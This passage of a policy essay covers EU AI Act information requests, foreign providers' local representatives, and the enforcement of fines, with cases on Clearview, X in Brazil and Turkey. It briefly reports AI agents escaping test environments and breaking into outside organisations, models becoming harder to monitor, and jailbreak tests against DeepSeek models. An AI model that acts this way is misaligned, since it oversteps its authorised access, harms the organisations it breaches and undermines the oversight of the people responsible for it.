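- how they protect their models, both online and physically, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
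- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen said that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. So whether a developer received a request does not show whether the Commission thinks it is following the rules.

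The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. This was a sensible way to choose, because officials can check online for a published summary. Many of the recipients had therefore already ignored the Commission once, which makes them a harder test for any representative than companies that cooperate.

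A provider that stays silent doesn't face a fine immediately. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a new request, and a provider that ignores that one too risks a penalty.

The AI Office called its letter a "Simple request for information". The name seems to come from EU competition law, where a company may lawfully leave a "simple request" unanswered but can be fined for a misleading reply. The AI Act, however, lists failing to comply with a request for information as a finable breach, without mentioning a second request. Sending a second request before a fine therefore looks like the Commission's choice of procedure, and a provider shouldn't treat the first letter as optional.

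Even if a provider failed to respond again, a fine would take time, because the Commission's rules on proceedings give a company access to the file and a chance to comment in writing on preliminary findings. The rules have been in force since 10 August and are reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The procedure makes it important to know when a request arrived. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has no representative and the AI Office emails its general contact address. Months later, when the Office wants to fine the company for not replying, the company can claim that nobody read the email. That excuse would be much weaker if the Office had sent the request to a representative in Paris with authority to receive it. A representative probably adds more at this stage than in a cooperative exchange, because the later steps depend on the record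 of delivery.

### Questions about the summer's incidents

The requests came soon after several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. An OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received them because the Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

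In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission needed several rounds of questions even though OpenAI and Anthropic were easy to find and had already handed over documents. An outside representative could do little to shorten that process. The answers are in the logs or known to a few engineers, and the representative's file would probably hold little about an incident that happened after the provider compiled it. A regulator investigating an incident should ask the representative mainly for a meeting with those engineers and keep the document request short.

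Legal experts also dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, while a company may run its internal tests on a model it hasn't released. A representative's mandate concerns the models the provider supplies in the Union, so a provider could argue that questions about an unreleased model fall outside the mandate and that only its headquarters can answer them. A drafter can prevent this by having the mandate cover any request to the provider under the Act, whichever model it concerns.

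### What a representative says about the requests

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who handles such requests as a representative of general-purpose AI providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He takes the August requests to mean that it now expects providers to have worked out whether their models fall under the rules, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the EU's code of practice or complied in some other way. He found the letter less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

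This shows that at least some requests pass through representatives, and that the representative sees enough of them to compare. Korea's nine agents at one address seem to have achieved less. It doesn't show whether the answers were good or came faster than they would have from the provider itself.

Mätzler also has a commercial interest in telling providers that the AI Office expects them to have a representative. He founded Prighter, a Vienna firm that sells this service and that DeepSeek chose as its GDPR representative. He names no clients in the article. His claim is still right for most foreign providers.

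Much of the other commentary also comes from sellers, including Bell, EDPO and Vermeulen, and law firms sell advice on the same rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), for instance, advises providers to set up procedures for answering requests and giving access to models. These writers know the practice well, and their accounts of what the law requires are mostly easy to check. Claims that representation works deserve more caution, because when a representative only forwards mail, neither the representative nor the client has a reason to advertise it.

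A specialist firm has one advantage over a lone lawyer because it sees requests to several providers and learns what the AI Office looks for. But the Office sent its letters to more than 30 companies in the same week. A small firm representing ten of them would have to prepare ten technical replies at about the same time, getting information from different engineers for each. Before relying on a representative, a provider should ask how many of its other clients would receive the same letter.

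### Did any requests go to Chinese developers?

Neither the Commission nor any Chinese developer seems to have confirmed that a Chinese developer received a request. The closest thing to a public answer is a Commission spokesman's statement that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, reported by Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. "Asia" could mean China, Korea, Japan or several other countries.

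A Chinese developer of open-weight models would fit the Commission's selection criteria if it had not published a summary of its training data. But it might lawfully have no representative to receive the letter, because Article 54 exempts open-source models. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence, so it may well qualify for that model. The exemption leaves the copyright duties in place, and the 30-odd companies had to answer for those duties. The exemption therefore removes the requirement to appoint a representative for some of the companies the Commission most needed to reach in August.

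Prighter doesn't solve this problem. DeepSeek appointed it under the GDPR to deal with privacy regulators and users. Unless DeepSeek has also given it a mandate under the AI Act, Prighter has no duty to accept a letter about copyright or model security, or to hold any of the technical documentation. The Commission could ask Prighter whether it has such a mandate, but the public can't tell, because the AI Act has no register of representatives. A drafter could close the gap by requiring a foreign company's representative under one of the country's digital laws to accept notices under all of them, even if it has no duty to answer them.

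By early August 2026, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, but no Chinese model developer had, according to Zhang Ying (2026), writing on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The only Chinese company she found on the list was the computer maker Lenovo. This is a weak sign of how Chinese developers approach Brussels, because the code covers duties other than naming a representative, and a company can comply with the law without signing it. She also suggests that if a Chinese developer worked closely with the EU, Beijing might restrict the export of its most advanced models.

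Chinese law may also affect the replies. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the AI Office counts as such a body, but a cautious developer might wait for permission before answering. This is a good argument for the AI Act's requirement that the representative keep a copy of the technical documentation in the Union. If the copy is already in Paris, the AI Office can ask for it there without anyone in China having to approve the reply, although the developer must have been willing to send it.

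This is becoming more important because European companies are using more Chinese AI. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that authorities worry about companies adopting these tools unknowingly, for example through open-source software that relies on them. Zhang gives the example of Siemens, which has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its engineering software.

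When a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no data need go to China, so the privacy complaints against DeepSeek mostly don't apply, but the safety complaints still do. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models on its own hardware, using 17 well-known ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Christakis reports that the models obeyed 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. A regulator that wanted to know why would have to ask the developer, and for an exempt open-source model there may be no representative to pass on the question.

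The AI Office could show whether representatives help. In one week it sent similar copyright questions to more than 30 companies, some presumably with a representative and some without. It could publish anonymous counts of how many companies in each group answered by the deadline and how many needed a second request. Companies that appoint a representative are probably more willing to comply anyway, so the difference would overstate the representative's effect. But if there were no difference, lawmakers would have good reason to doubt that an appointment alone gets regulators better answers.

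## Collecting fines from a provider with no local assets

The AI Office can fine a provider that keeps ignoring it, but the Office may never collect the fine if the provider has no assets in the Union. European privacy regulators have faced this problem for years. Their simplest cases concern companies that named no representative.

### A fine for naming nobody

Locatefamily.com, a free website for finding lost relatives and old friends, publishes names, addresses and phone numbers, including those of about 700,000 Dutch residents. By July 2019 several European regulators had received complaints about it, and many people could not get their details removed. The company told the Dutch regulator that it was outside the EU, had no representative there and offered no services to people there. The regulator disagreed on the last point and fined it €525,000 on 10 December 2020 for not appointing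 a representative, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Locatefamily.com fined EUR 525,000 for failure to appoint an EU representative* (2021).

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative in the EU, not for publishing people's addresses. In its press release, *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), the regulator explained that people struggled to have their data deleted because the company had nobody in the EU they could ask. It considered how many people this affected and for how long. The GDPR allowed a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for this breach.

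The regulator also ordered the company to name a representative by 18 March 2021 or pay €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000. A company that did nothing would reach that limit in twelve weeks, after which further delay would not increase the penalty.

There is no public sign that Locatefamily.com paid anything. When the regulator announced the fine in May 2021, the Dutch news site Computable reported that it was unclear whether the company had named a representative. The regulator had not established where the company was, although the company's web host pointed to Canada. For Kastlová's study, the regulator later raised a question about collecting such fines, which suggests that it had not found a way by itself.

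### Companies that gave in

An earlier Dutch case ended better. In July 2014, under the privacy law that preceded the GDPR, the same regulator ordered WhatsApp to name a Dutch representative or pay €10,000 a day. Simmons & Simmons' *No processing without representation* puts the maximum at €1 million. WhatsApp objected that the GDPR would soon require only one representative for all of Europe. A court in The Hague rejected this and its other arguments in November 2016, according to IAPP's *The WhatsApp wake-up call for companies doing business in the EU*. Before the penalty became final, WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland, so it no longer needed a representative.

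More recent cases are harder to interpret, because regulators usually punish a missing representative along with several other breaches. Character Technologies had named a representative by the time Italy fined it in 2026, so the fine can't have prompted the appointment. DeepSeek named one within a week of Greece's order, without being fined. Both companies wanted European users and could expect to earn money from them, whereas Locatefamily.com offered a free service and had no visible business in Europe to protect.

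### Clearview AI

The hardest case is Clearview AI, a New York company that collects photos of faces from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into numbers describing the face's geometry, and customers search the collection by uploading a picture. Clearview claims to have more than 60 billion images and sells mainly to police forces and governments.

Four EU regulators have fined Clearview. As with DeepSeek, each regulator can act against the company separately but can fine it only over people in its own country, according to heise online's *Clearview*.

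| Country | Date of decision | Fine | Missing representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to name one |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million | Counted as a breach |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million in May 2023 | Fine seems to rest on other breaches |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued breaches | Counted as a breach |

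The Italian order appears in EDPB's *Facial recognition*, and DataGuidance's *Greece* (2022) lists the missing representative among the reasons for the Greek fine. The Dutch regulator also found that Clearview had no representative, according to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It found too that Clearview had ignored two people who asked to see their data, and representatives exist to receive such requests.

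Clearview seems to have paid none of these fines. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reported that the French and Greek fines were still unpaid in September 2024. In October 2025, Foo and Marchandon reported for Reuters that the privacy group noyb still considered the fines, which by then totaled about €96 million, unpaid.

Clearview did not name a representative either, and it still had none in the Union in June 2026, according to Vlačihová in *60 miliard tváří*. Vlačihová adds that Greece tried to serve its decision on the company but failed.

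Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, told the Associated Press that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024). Events so far support his claim that the decision is unenforceable, though he may be wrong that it was unlawful and lacked due process.

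A company that hasn't paid a fine may still be within the regulator's reach. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in privacy fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Many of the companies it supervises have large offices in Dublin. An Irish court has to confirm a fine before it becomes payable, and appeals can take years, but the regulator can expect to collect whatever survives them. Clearview, by contrast, let the Dutch deadline pass and still didn't pay.

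### The British appeal

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested enforcement in court. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined it £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice, according to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025). In October 2023 a tribunal held that Clearview's work fell outside the GDPR. Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed this and sent the case back for a decision on the substance. Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

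The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and there was no sign of a ruling by early December. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges have three questions before them:

- whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, which would bring a foreign company under the GDPR;
- if it doesn't, whether its work relates closely enough to monitoring by its customers;
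- if so, whether the work is nevertheless exempt because those customers are foreign states.

Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that only governments can claim the protection governments enjoy. The duty to name a representative depends on the same territorial test, so if Clearview wins on the first two questions, it won't need a British representative either.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argues that having to delete its British data could end its business. That is hard to reconcile with its view of the Dutch orders. Clearview may fear that police forces and investors elsewhere would take a ruling by senior English judges more seriously than a regulator's decision, or it may have thought it could win.

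Three London barristers act for Clearview, according to Crane's *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope* (2026). The regulator can therefore write to someone in London about the case, although Clearview never accepted a duty to name a representative. Clearview appointed local counsel when it wanted something from a local court, as a lawyer does when asking to appear *pro hac vice*.

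### Going after the managers

When the Dutch regulator announced its fine, it also said it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. According to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are liable if they know the company is breaking the GDPR, could stop it and choose not to. More than two years later, no action against a director seems to have followed.

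On 28 October 2025 noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, tried another route by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to its fines, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act does so for some breaches. In a criminal case, prosecutors can act against individuals and use EU procedures for cross-border cooperation. Managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

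A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they don't seem to have announced any charges. If they took up the case, they could use the mutual legal assistance treaties with the United States. But extradition generally requires conduct that both countries treat as a serious crime, and American prosecutors have not treated collecting public photos as one. The practical threat to Clearview's managers is probably that they could no longer safely visit Europe, which is a mild threat to an executive who never needs to go there.

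### What a regulator can do with an unpaid fine

If a European regulator fines a foreign AI developer €2 million over its chatbot and the developer doesn't respond, the regulator can take several steps, but a local representative would help with only some of them.

1. Deliver the decision and wait for the time to appeal to run out. Until then the regulator usually can't collect. A representative with power to accept official papers is most useful here. Greece might have served its decision on Clearview in a day.
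2. Look for property in the country, such as bank accounts, equipment or registered trademarks. A representative may know what the developer owns locally, but its own assets are safe unless the law makes it liable. A bond would help much more.
3. Intercept money on its way to the developer. A court can order someone who owes the developer money to pay the regulator instead. A representative adds little, unless it also sells the product and holds the takings.
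4. Ask a court in the developer's home country to enforce the fine. American courts would almost certainly refuse, whether or not the developer had a representative. In the case of Locatefamily.com, though, a written mandate would at least have told the regulator which company it was dealing with and where.
5. Pursue the managers. Under Wolfsen's test the regulator has to prove that they knew about the breach. A representative that kept proof of sending each notice to a named executive would supply that evidence. The regulator could do without it in Clearview's case, because the company's chief legal officer had commented on the decision.

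Blocking the service is a separate remedy. It may stop the breach, but it collects nothing.

The third step is promising for AI because many chatbots charge subscriptions. Suppose the developer has 5,000 subscribers in the country who each pay €20 a month. Collecting from each subscriber would be impractical, but if they subscribed through an app store, the store would owe the developer about €100,000 a month, less its commission. The regulator would need at least 20 months to recover €2 million. The developer would probably withdraw the app long before then, ending both the payments and the chatbot's use of the store. The companies that run Apple's and Google's European app stores are in Ireland, so a regulator in another country might need help from the Irish authorities.

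None of this works against Clearview. Fortune (2024) reports that the Dutch regulator has warned that using Clearview's services is illegal, but that the company says it serves only agencies outside the EU. If that is true, nobody in the Netherlands owes it money. The same is largely true of a developer that gives its model away as a free download.

### Do only law-abiding companies appoint?

In the *Rondón* case, the lawyers defending LexisNexis told the High Court in London that "the bad guys do not appoint Article 27 representatives". The judge made a similar point, calling an appointment a signal of good intent. This supports the objection that a representative requirement mostly binds companies that would have answered the regulator anyway. Regulators ordered both Clearview and Locatefamily.com to name a representative, for example, and there is no sign that either did.

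To fine a company for not appointing a representative, a regulator must show that the representative is missing and that the law applies to the company. Bell makes the usual point that a missing representative is easy to prove. According to Sator and Mätzler, in *Commentary on Dutch DPA's fine for not appointing an EU representative*, checking the company's privacy policy is enough. Showing that the law applies can be much harder. Locatefamily.com, DeepSeek and Clearview all denied that it applied to them, and British courts have spent more than three years on the question for Clearview alone. WSGR Data Advisor points out that the Dutch decision on Locatefamily.com doesn't specify why the regulator thought the site offered services in the Union.

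A drafter can shorten that argument by tying the duty to a number, such as users in the country, as Korea does. The regulator could then estimate the figure from app-store downloads or web traffic and, if the provider disagrees, require it to produce its own numbers.

Being able to prove a breach easily also matters less once a company has decided not to pay. Clearview's regulators had already established that it was processing people's faces unlawfully, which is far more serious than having no representative. Adding the missing representative to their findings did not make the fine easier to collect.

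But some companies fall between willing and defiant. WhatsApp contested its penalty in court but came onshore, and DeepSeek told Italy that European law didn't apply to it but named a representative. In 2021 Sator and Mätzler thought that the vast majority of foreign companies required to appoint a representative hadn't done so, either because they didn't know about the duty or because they were taking the risk. They gave no figures, but it is plausible that most companies without a representative are inattentive rather than hostile. A short letter might be enough to get many of them to appoint one.

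A regulator could test this cheaply by picking 200 foreign providers that have no representative, writing to a random half of them, and counting how many in each half had named one six months later. If the letters made little difference, the objection would look much stronger, and the regulator would have learned this without spending a year and a half on one website.

If a provider refuses to name a representative, the law needs to act on someone within reach. It could forbid businesses from buying an AI service from a provider that should be on a public register of representatives and isn't. Dutch organisations can't easily judge whether a supplier's database breaks privacy law, but they could check the register, much as the AI Act makes importers of high-risk systems check before they sell. The provider would lose sales even if it never paid a fine. Clearview would lose nothing if, as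 it says, it has no European customers, because all it takes from Europe is photographs that anyone can download.

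## Blocking services and threatening local staff to force an appointment

Clearview could ignore Europe's regulators because it had no business there to lose. The social network X, by contrast, had between 20 and 40 million users in Brazil. When a Supreme Court judge blocked it there in 2024, partly for having no representative, it named one within three weeks. Turkey used fines and a ban on advertising to get nearly all the large platforms to appoint representatives in 2020 and 2021. Turkish courts have since ordered platforms to block hundreds of accounts, including an opposition mayor's. Governments that copy these methods for AI might also use them for other purposes.

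### Looking for X's representative

The Brazilian dispute began with posts about a federal police officer who worked on investigations led by Justice Alexandre de Moraes. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), users published photographs of the officer and his family, one titled "Wanted". On 7 August 2024 Moraes gave X two hours to block a list of accounts, or pay R$50,000 (about $9,000) for each day of delay.

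In his vote to uphold the later suspension, Moraes (2024) recounts how the court tried to deliver his orders:

1. On 12 August the court emailed X's address for government requests. X did not obey.
2. Moraes imposed the fine and sent an official to notify X's legal representative, Diego de Lima Gualda. The phone number on file didn't reach him, and one of X's lawyers said he no longer had the job.
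3. X's Brazilian company eventually named his successor, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, and gave an email address for her. The official wrote to it, got no answer and returned the order undelivered.
4. On 16 August the court sent a new order to X's lawyer, who confirmed that she had received it.

X had an office, lawyers and a representative in Brazil, but the court still couldn't find the right person. A public register and a deadline for reporting changes, such as the 15 days in the AI LEAD Act, would have spared the official most of this search.

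The order of 16 August gave X 24 hours to obey. If it did not, Conceição would personally owe R$20,000 a day on top of the company's fine, lose her position and face arrest for disobedience. The next day X published the order and announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, but it kept the service running for Brazilian users. The threat therefore left the court without a local representative, and the accounts stayed up.

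X had also told the court that its Brazilian company and representative had no power to run the platform or to decide whether it obeyed court orders. Korean subsidiaries of Google and Meta gave the same excuse. Moraes used X's statement against it, as evidence that Musk made these decisions himself.

### A block, and another company's money

On 24 August Moraes ruled that the Brazilian companies of X and Starlink, the satellite internet provider, formed a single group under Musk's command. This made them all liable for X's fines, and the court froze Starlink's accounts. On the evening of 28 August he gave X 24 hours to name a new representative, according to AP's *Brazilian judge suspends Musk's X platform* (2024). X missed the deadline, and on 30 August he suspended the platform throughout Brazil until it obeyed the blocking orders, paid its fines and named a representative.

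He also told Apple and Google to remove X and virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people get round a block, from their app stores. He put that instruction on hold the same day, but anyone who used a VPN to reach X still risked a fine of R$50,000 a day. A panel of the court backed the suspension on 2 September. Justice Luiz Fux agreed but said the decision should not apply to people who had taken no part in the case, Brasil de Fato reported.

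On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to move R$18.35 million to the treasury, and they confirmed the transfer the next day, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Congresso em Foco reported that Starlink paid R$11.07 million of this and X paid the other R$7.28 million. Moraes then unfroze the accounts.

Starlink had asked the court to release its funds because it wasn't part of the case against X, but Justice Cristiano Zanin refused, according to Fortune (2024). Musk objected that SpaceX, Starlink's parent, has other shareholders. The legal scholar Lênio Streck, quoted by MercoPress (2024), asked what Starlink could have done to prevent another company's conduct. His question is fair, and Moraes's answer, that one man controlled both companies, barely addresses the other investors. But no European regulator has collected anything comparable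 from Clearview. An AI developer may also belong to a larger group with property in the country, as Alibaba's Qwen team does in many places. A legislature that wants to reach such property should specify in advance how closely the companies must be linked, so that a judge doesn't have to decide during a dispute.

X named Conceição again on 20 September. According to A Gazeta do Acre (2024), it had to pay R$10 million because users had regained access for two days during the suspension, and R$300,000 for having had no representative, in addition to the R$18.35 million. The total was about $5.2 million. Global Voices' *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down* (2024) reports that X first sent its payment to the wrong bank account. Moraes restored the service on 8 October.

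The fine for the missing representative was about 1% of the total, so it can't have mattered much to X. Human Rights Watch reported that Brazilian media attributed Musk's retreat to the freeze on Starlink's accounts. But Moraes had released the accounts about a week before X appointed a representative, and X was still blocked. By then, the loss of users and advertising in one of X's biggest markets probably mattered more, though Musk may have feared a second freeze.

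### What X's appointment was worth

The forced appointment did little more than meet the court's conditions. Sá Pessoa and Ortutay (2024), in *Musk's X to be reinstated in Brazil after complying with Supreme Court*, found that Conceição worked for BR4Business, a business services firm with a two-page website. Receptionists at three of its listed addresses in São Paulo said the offices were empty and the firm's employees worked remotely. Fabio de Sa e Silva, a Brazilian lawyer and professor, told them the arrangement was legal but the bare minimum.

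The new contract for X's representative in Brazil requires her to follow Brazilian law and court decisions, and lets her take on legal responsibility for X only with the company's prior written instruction. This protects her because she can prove what X told her to do, and the same record could help an investigator. An AI law could require every representative to keep the provider's instructions in writing.

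### Rumble, and Brazilian law since

The video platform Rumble had less to lose. It had cut off Brazilian users in 2023 over court orders to deactivate accounts, and returned only in early 2025, according to Firstpost. On 9 February Moraes ordered it to block Allan dos Santos, a right-wing blogger and fugitive from Brazilian justice living in the United States. Rumble's lawyers resigned, according to MercoPress's *De Moraes suspends Rumble in Brazil* (2025), and Moraes gave the company 48 hours to name a representative. Its chief executive said publicly that he would not comply. Moraes suspended Rumble on 21 February, and the telecoms regulator notified more than 20,000 internet providers, according to Viana's *Four key points to understanding Trump’s war against a Brazilian judge* (2025).

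Rumble and President Trump's media company had meanwhile sued in Florida, and their complaint covered the demand for a representative, according to NTD's *Brazil Judge Orders Suspension of Rumble Platform Amid Censorship Lawsuit*. On 25 February the American judge declined to issue an emergency order, reasoning that the companies didn't have to obey Moraes's orders because nobody had served them through the Hague Service Convention or another recognised channel. The ruling shows why a defiant company would refuse to appoint a representative, since one with power to accept papers would have made the orders much easier to serve.

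Moraes had pieced together X's duty to have a representative from the Civil Code's rules for foreign companies that the government has authorised to operate in Brazil, a telecoms law, and the general principle that companies active in the country must obey its courts. The duty has had a firmer legal basis since June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that internet platforms operating in Brazil must keep an office there and a representative with full powers to answer the authorities, carry out court orders and pay fines. The representative must be a legal entity. A law on protecting children online, passed that September, separately requires foreign companies to have a legal representative who can receive court papers and answer to the authorities.

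### Turkey's steps

Turkey first set out its sanctions in a law of July 2020, which requires foreign social media platforms with more than a million daily visits from Turkey to name a representative there. *Social Network Providers, Representatives and the Legal Framework*, by the Turkish free-expression association İFÖD, describes what followed.

| Step | Date | Platforms that gave way before the next step |
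|---|---|---|
| Deadline passes, warning | October 2020 | VKontakte, in early November |
| Fine of 10 million lira | 4 November 2020 | None of the nine platforms fined |
| Fine of 30 million lira | 11 December 2020 | YouTube, TikTok, Dailymotion, LinkedIn, Facebook and Instagram |
| Ban on new advertising | 19 January 2021 | Twitter (19 March), Pinterest (9 April) |
| Cut in bandwidth of 50%, then up to 90% | Possible from April and May 2021 | Turkey never used this step |

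Periscope, Twitter's video app, closed in March 2021 for everyone.

The fines can't have worried these companies. A platform that appointed a representative had to pay only a quarter of them, or 10 million lira in total, then roughly $1.3 million. The advertising ban was a bigger threat, and Facebook announced its decision the day before the ban took effect for the remaining platforms. The ban barred Turkish taxpayers from buying new advertisements on those platforms, so the government could enforce it entirely within Turkey.

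The next step on the published timetable was a 90% bandwidth cut, which would have made a platform nearly unusable. Twitter and Pinterest may therefore have appointed representatives as much to avoid the cut as to get their advertising back.

### Removal requests after the appointments

At first, the penalties for not appointing a representative were much heavier than those for ignoring orders about content, as Human Rights Watch and the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 noted in a statement carried by Eurasia Review's *Turkey*. Once the platforms had appointed representatives, Turkey raised the penalties for ignoring content orders. Since October 2022, a platform that does not carry out a court's removal or blocking order within 24 hours has been liable for the resulting damage. A platform with more than ten million daily visits must also give its representative full authority and liability in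 technical, administrative, legal and financial matters. The representative can be a person or a company, but a company must be wholly owned by the platform and, under rules from 2023, have at least 100 million lira in capital.

The platforms now comply with most Turkish requests to remove or block content. TikTok granted 91.8% of them in the first half of 2024, and Instagram granted nearly 80% over the year. After the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, Turkish courts ordered blocks on more than 700 X accounts with nearly 20 million followers in total, including those of journalists, student groups and a campaign against the murder of women. On 8 May X restricted İmamoğlu's account, which had 9.7 million followers, and Human Rights Watch (2025) protested in an open letter. The authorities also slowed down social media during the protests, according to Daryurek (2026),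 but they were responding to dissent, and the platforms already had representatives.

It is hard to establish how much of this is due to the representatives. X's compliance with Turkish and Indian orders rose sharply after Musk bought it, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group. Musk took over in October 2022, 18 months after the company set up a Turkish subsidiary. Turkey introduced its heavier penalties the same month, so the new owner and the new penalties are better explanations than the appointment alone.

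A company can have a local subsidiary and still refuse requests for user data. Turkish authorities sent Google's new subsidiary 124 such requests in 2023 and 72 in 2024, and İFÖD found that Google granted none of them. Meta and TikTok hand over data in more than 80% of cases. All three have Turkish companies that officials can write to, and the difference is what headquarters is willing to do. In January 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, promised to withdraw its representative if Turkey pressed it to act against its own standards, Bianet reported. Meta was still using a Turkish company in 2025, according to İFÖD's study.

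### Staff as hostages

Critics argue that governments want a local presence partly to have someone to threaten. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, called Turkey's requirement "an attempt to gain leverage". Human Rights Watch (2020) warned before the law passed that it would let the government have content removed at will.

India's 2021 rules require social media companies with more than five million registered users there to employ a chief compliance officer, a contact for the police and an officer who handles complaints, all resident in India. The compliance officer can be personally liable if the company doesn't take the care the rules require. That year the government threatened to arrest employees of Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp over posts about the farmers' protests, according to Sá Pessoa and Ortutay.

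Conceição could not block an account, so arresting her would have punished her for a decision that Musk had made in another country. X responded to the threat of arrest by closing its office. Defenders of such threats usually argue that a company can treat fines as a cost of doing business but will not let its staff go to prison. Moraes could add that X had already ignored a daily fine, and that Brazilian law makes managers answer for their own fault. But Reason Foundation's *How Brazil's X ban signals growing control over online free speech* cites legal scholars who hold that Brazilian procedure rules out criminal charges for disobedience when a lighter sanction, such as a fine, is available.

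Companies also learn to keep people out of reach. İFÖD's *The Illusion of Transparency and the Digital Obedience Regime* reports that the platforms' Turkish companies have foreign entities as managers, and that the people who act for those entities live abroad. İFÖD rightly considers this a way of satisfying the law on paper, but it is also what any sensible lawyer would recommend in a country that threatens to arrest representatives. A regulator who wants to talk to a knowledgeable executive in person is more likely to meet one if the executive is sure of not being detained.

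### Safeguards

Several limits on a representative rule follow from these cases:

- **A firm as representative.** Brazil's court now insists on a legal entity. This isn't enough by itself, since Conceição worked for a firm and Moraes still threatened her by name.
- **No criminal liability for the provider's breaches.** The people who run the representative could still face prosecution for their own crimes, such as forging a document or destroying evidence.
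- **An appeal for the company.** Moraes's panel had held that X could not appeal against orders to block its users' accounts. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Brazil’s Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* (2024) objected that the affected users may never hear of an order, and asked the full court to review the decisions. Moraes led the inquiries, issued the orders and then voted on whether to uphold them. A different judge should decide whether to block a service.
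- **Graded steps.** Human Rights Watch found no sign in the leaked decisions that Moraes had weighed the rights of X's millions of users, and asked for measures short of a shutdown. It also called the VPN fine disproportionate. Someone who used a VPN just to save old posts risked 25 times the monthly minimum wage.
- **Orders limited to the country.** The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee in Washington accuses Brazilian officials of using daily fines to get accounts removed worldwide. The committee is a party to the political quarrel, but the rule it implies is reasonable. A national authority should be able to have content or a model withdrawn from its own market and no further.

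Turkey's law had several of these features. Its steps were gradual, the larger platforms appointed companies, and only a judge could approve a bandwidth cut. It still served censorship, because Turkish law lets judges block accounts on broad public-order grounds, and they did so very quickly. Procedural safeguards can't make up for that. The most useful protection in an AI law is probably a short list of what the authority may demand through the representative, such as safety records, answers about incidents and the correction of specific breaches. Without one, a government could use the representative to dictate what a chatbot may say about a jailed politician. That is a realistic worry, since in July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some answers by Grok, the chatbot on X, that it considered insulting to President Erdoğan.

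### Blocking a hosted chatbot

A state can block a chatbot as Brazil blocked X. Internet providers can block the website, and app stores can remove the app. Italy has blocked DeepSeek's chatbot since January 2025. X's users regained access for two days during Brazil's block, but a blocked company still loses most of its ordinary customers.

Blocking an AI provider may harm users more than blocking a social network. Losing X meant losing an audience and a source of news. If a business has built a foreign model into its customer service or accounting, its own products could stop working overnight because the provider has not appointed a representative.

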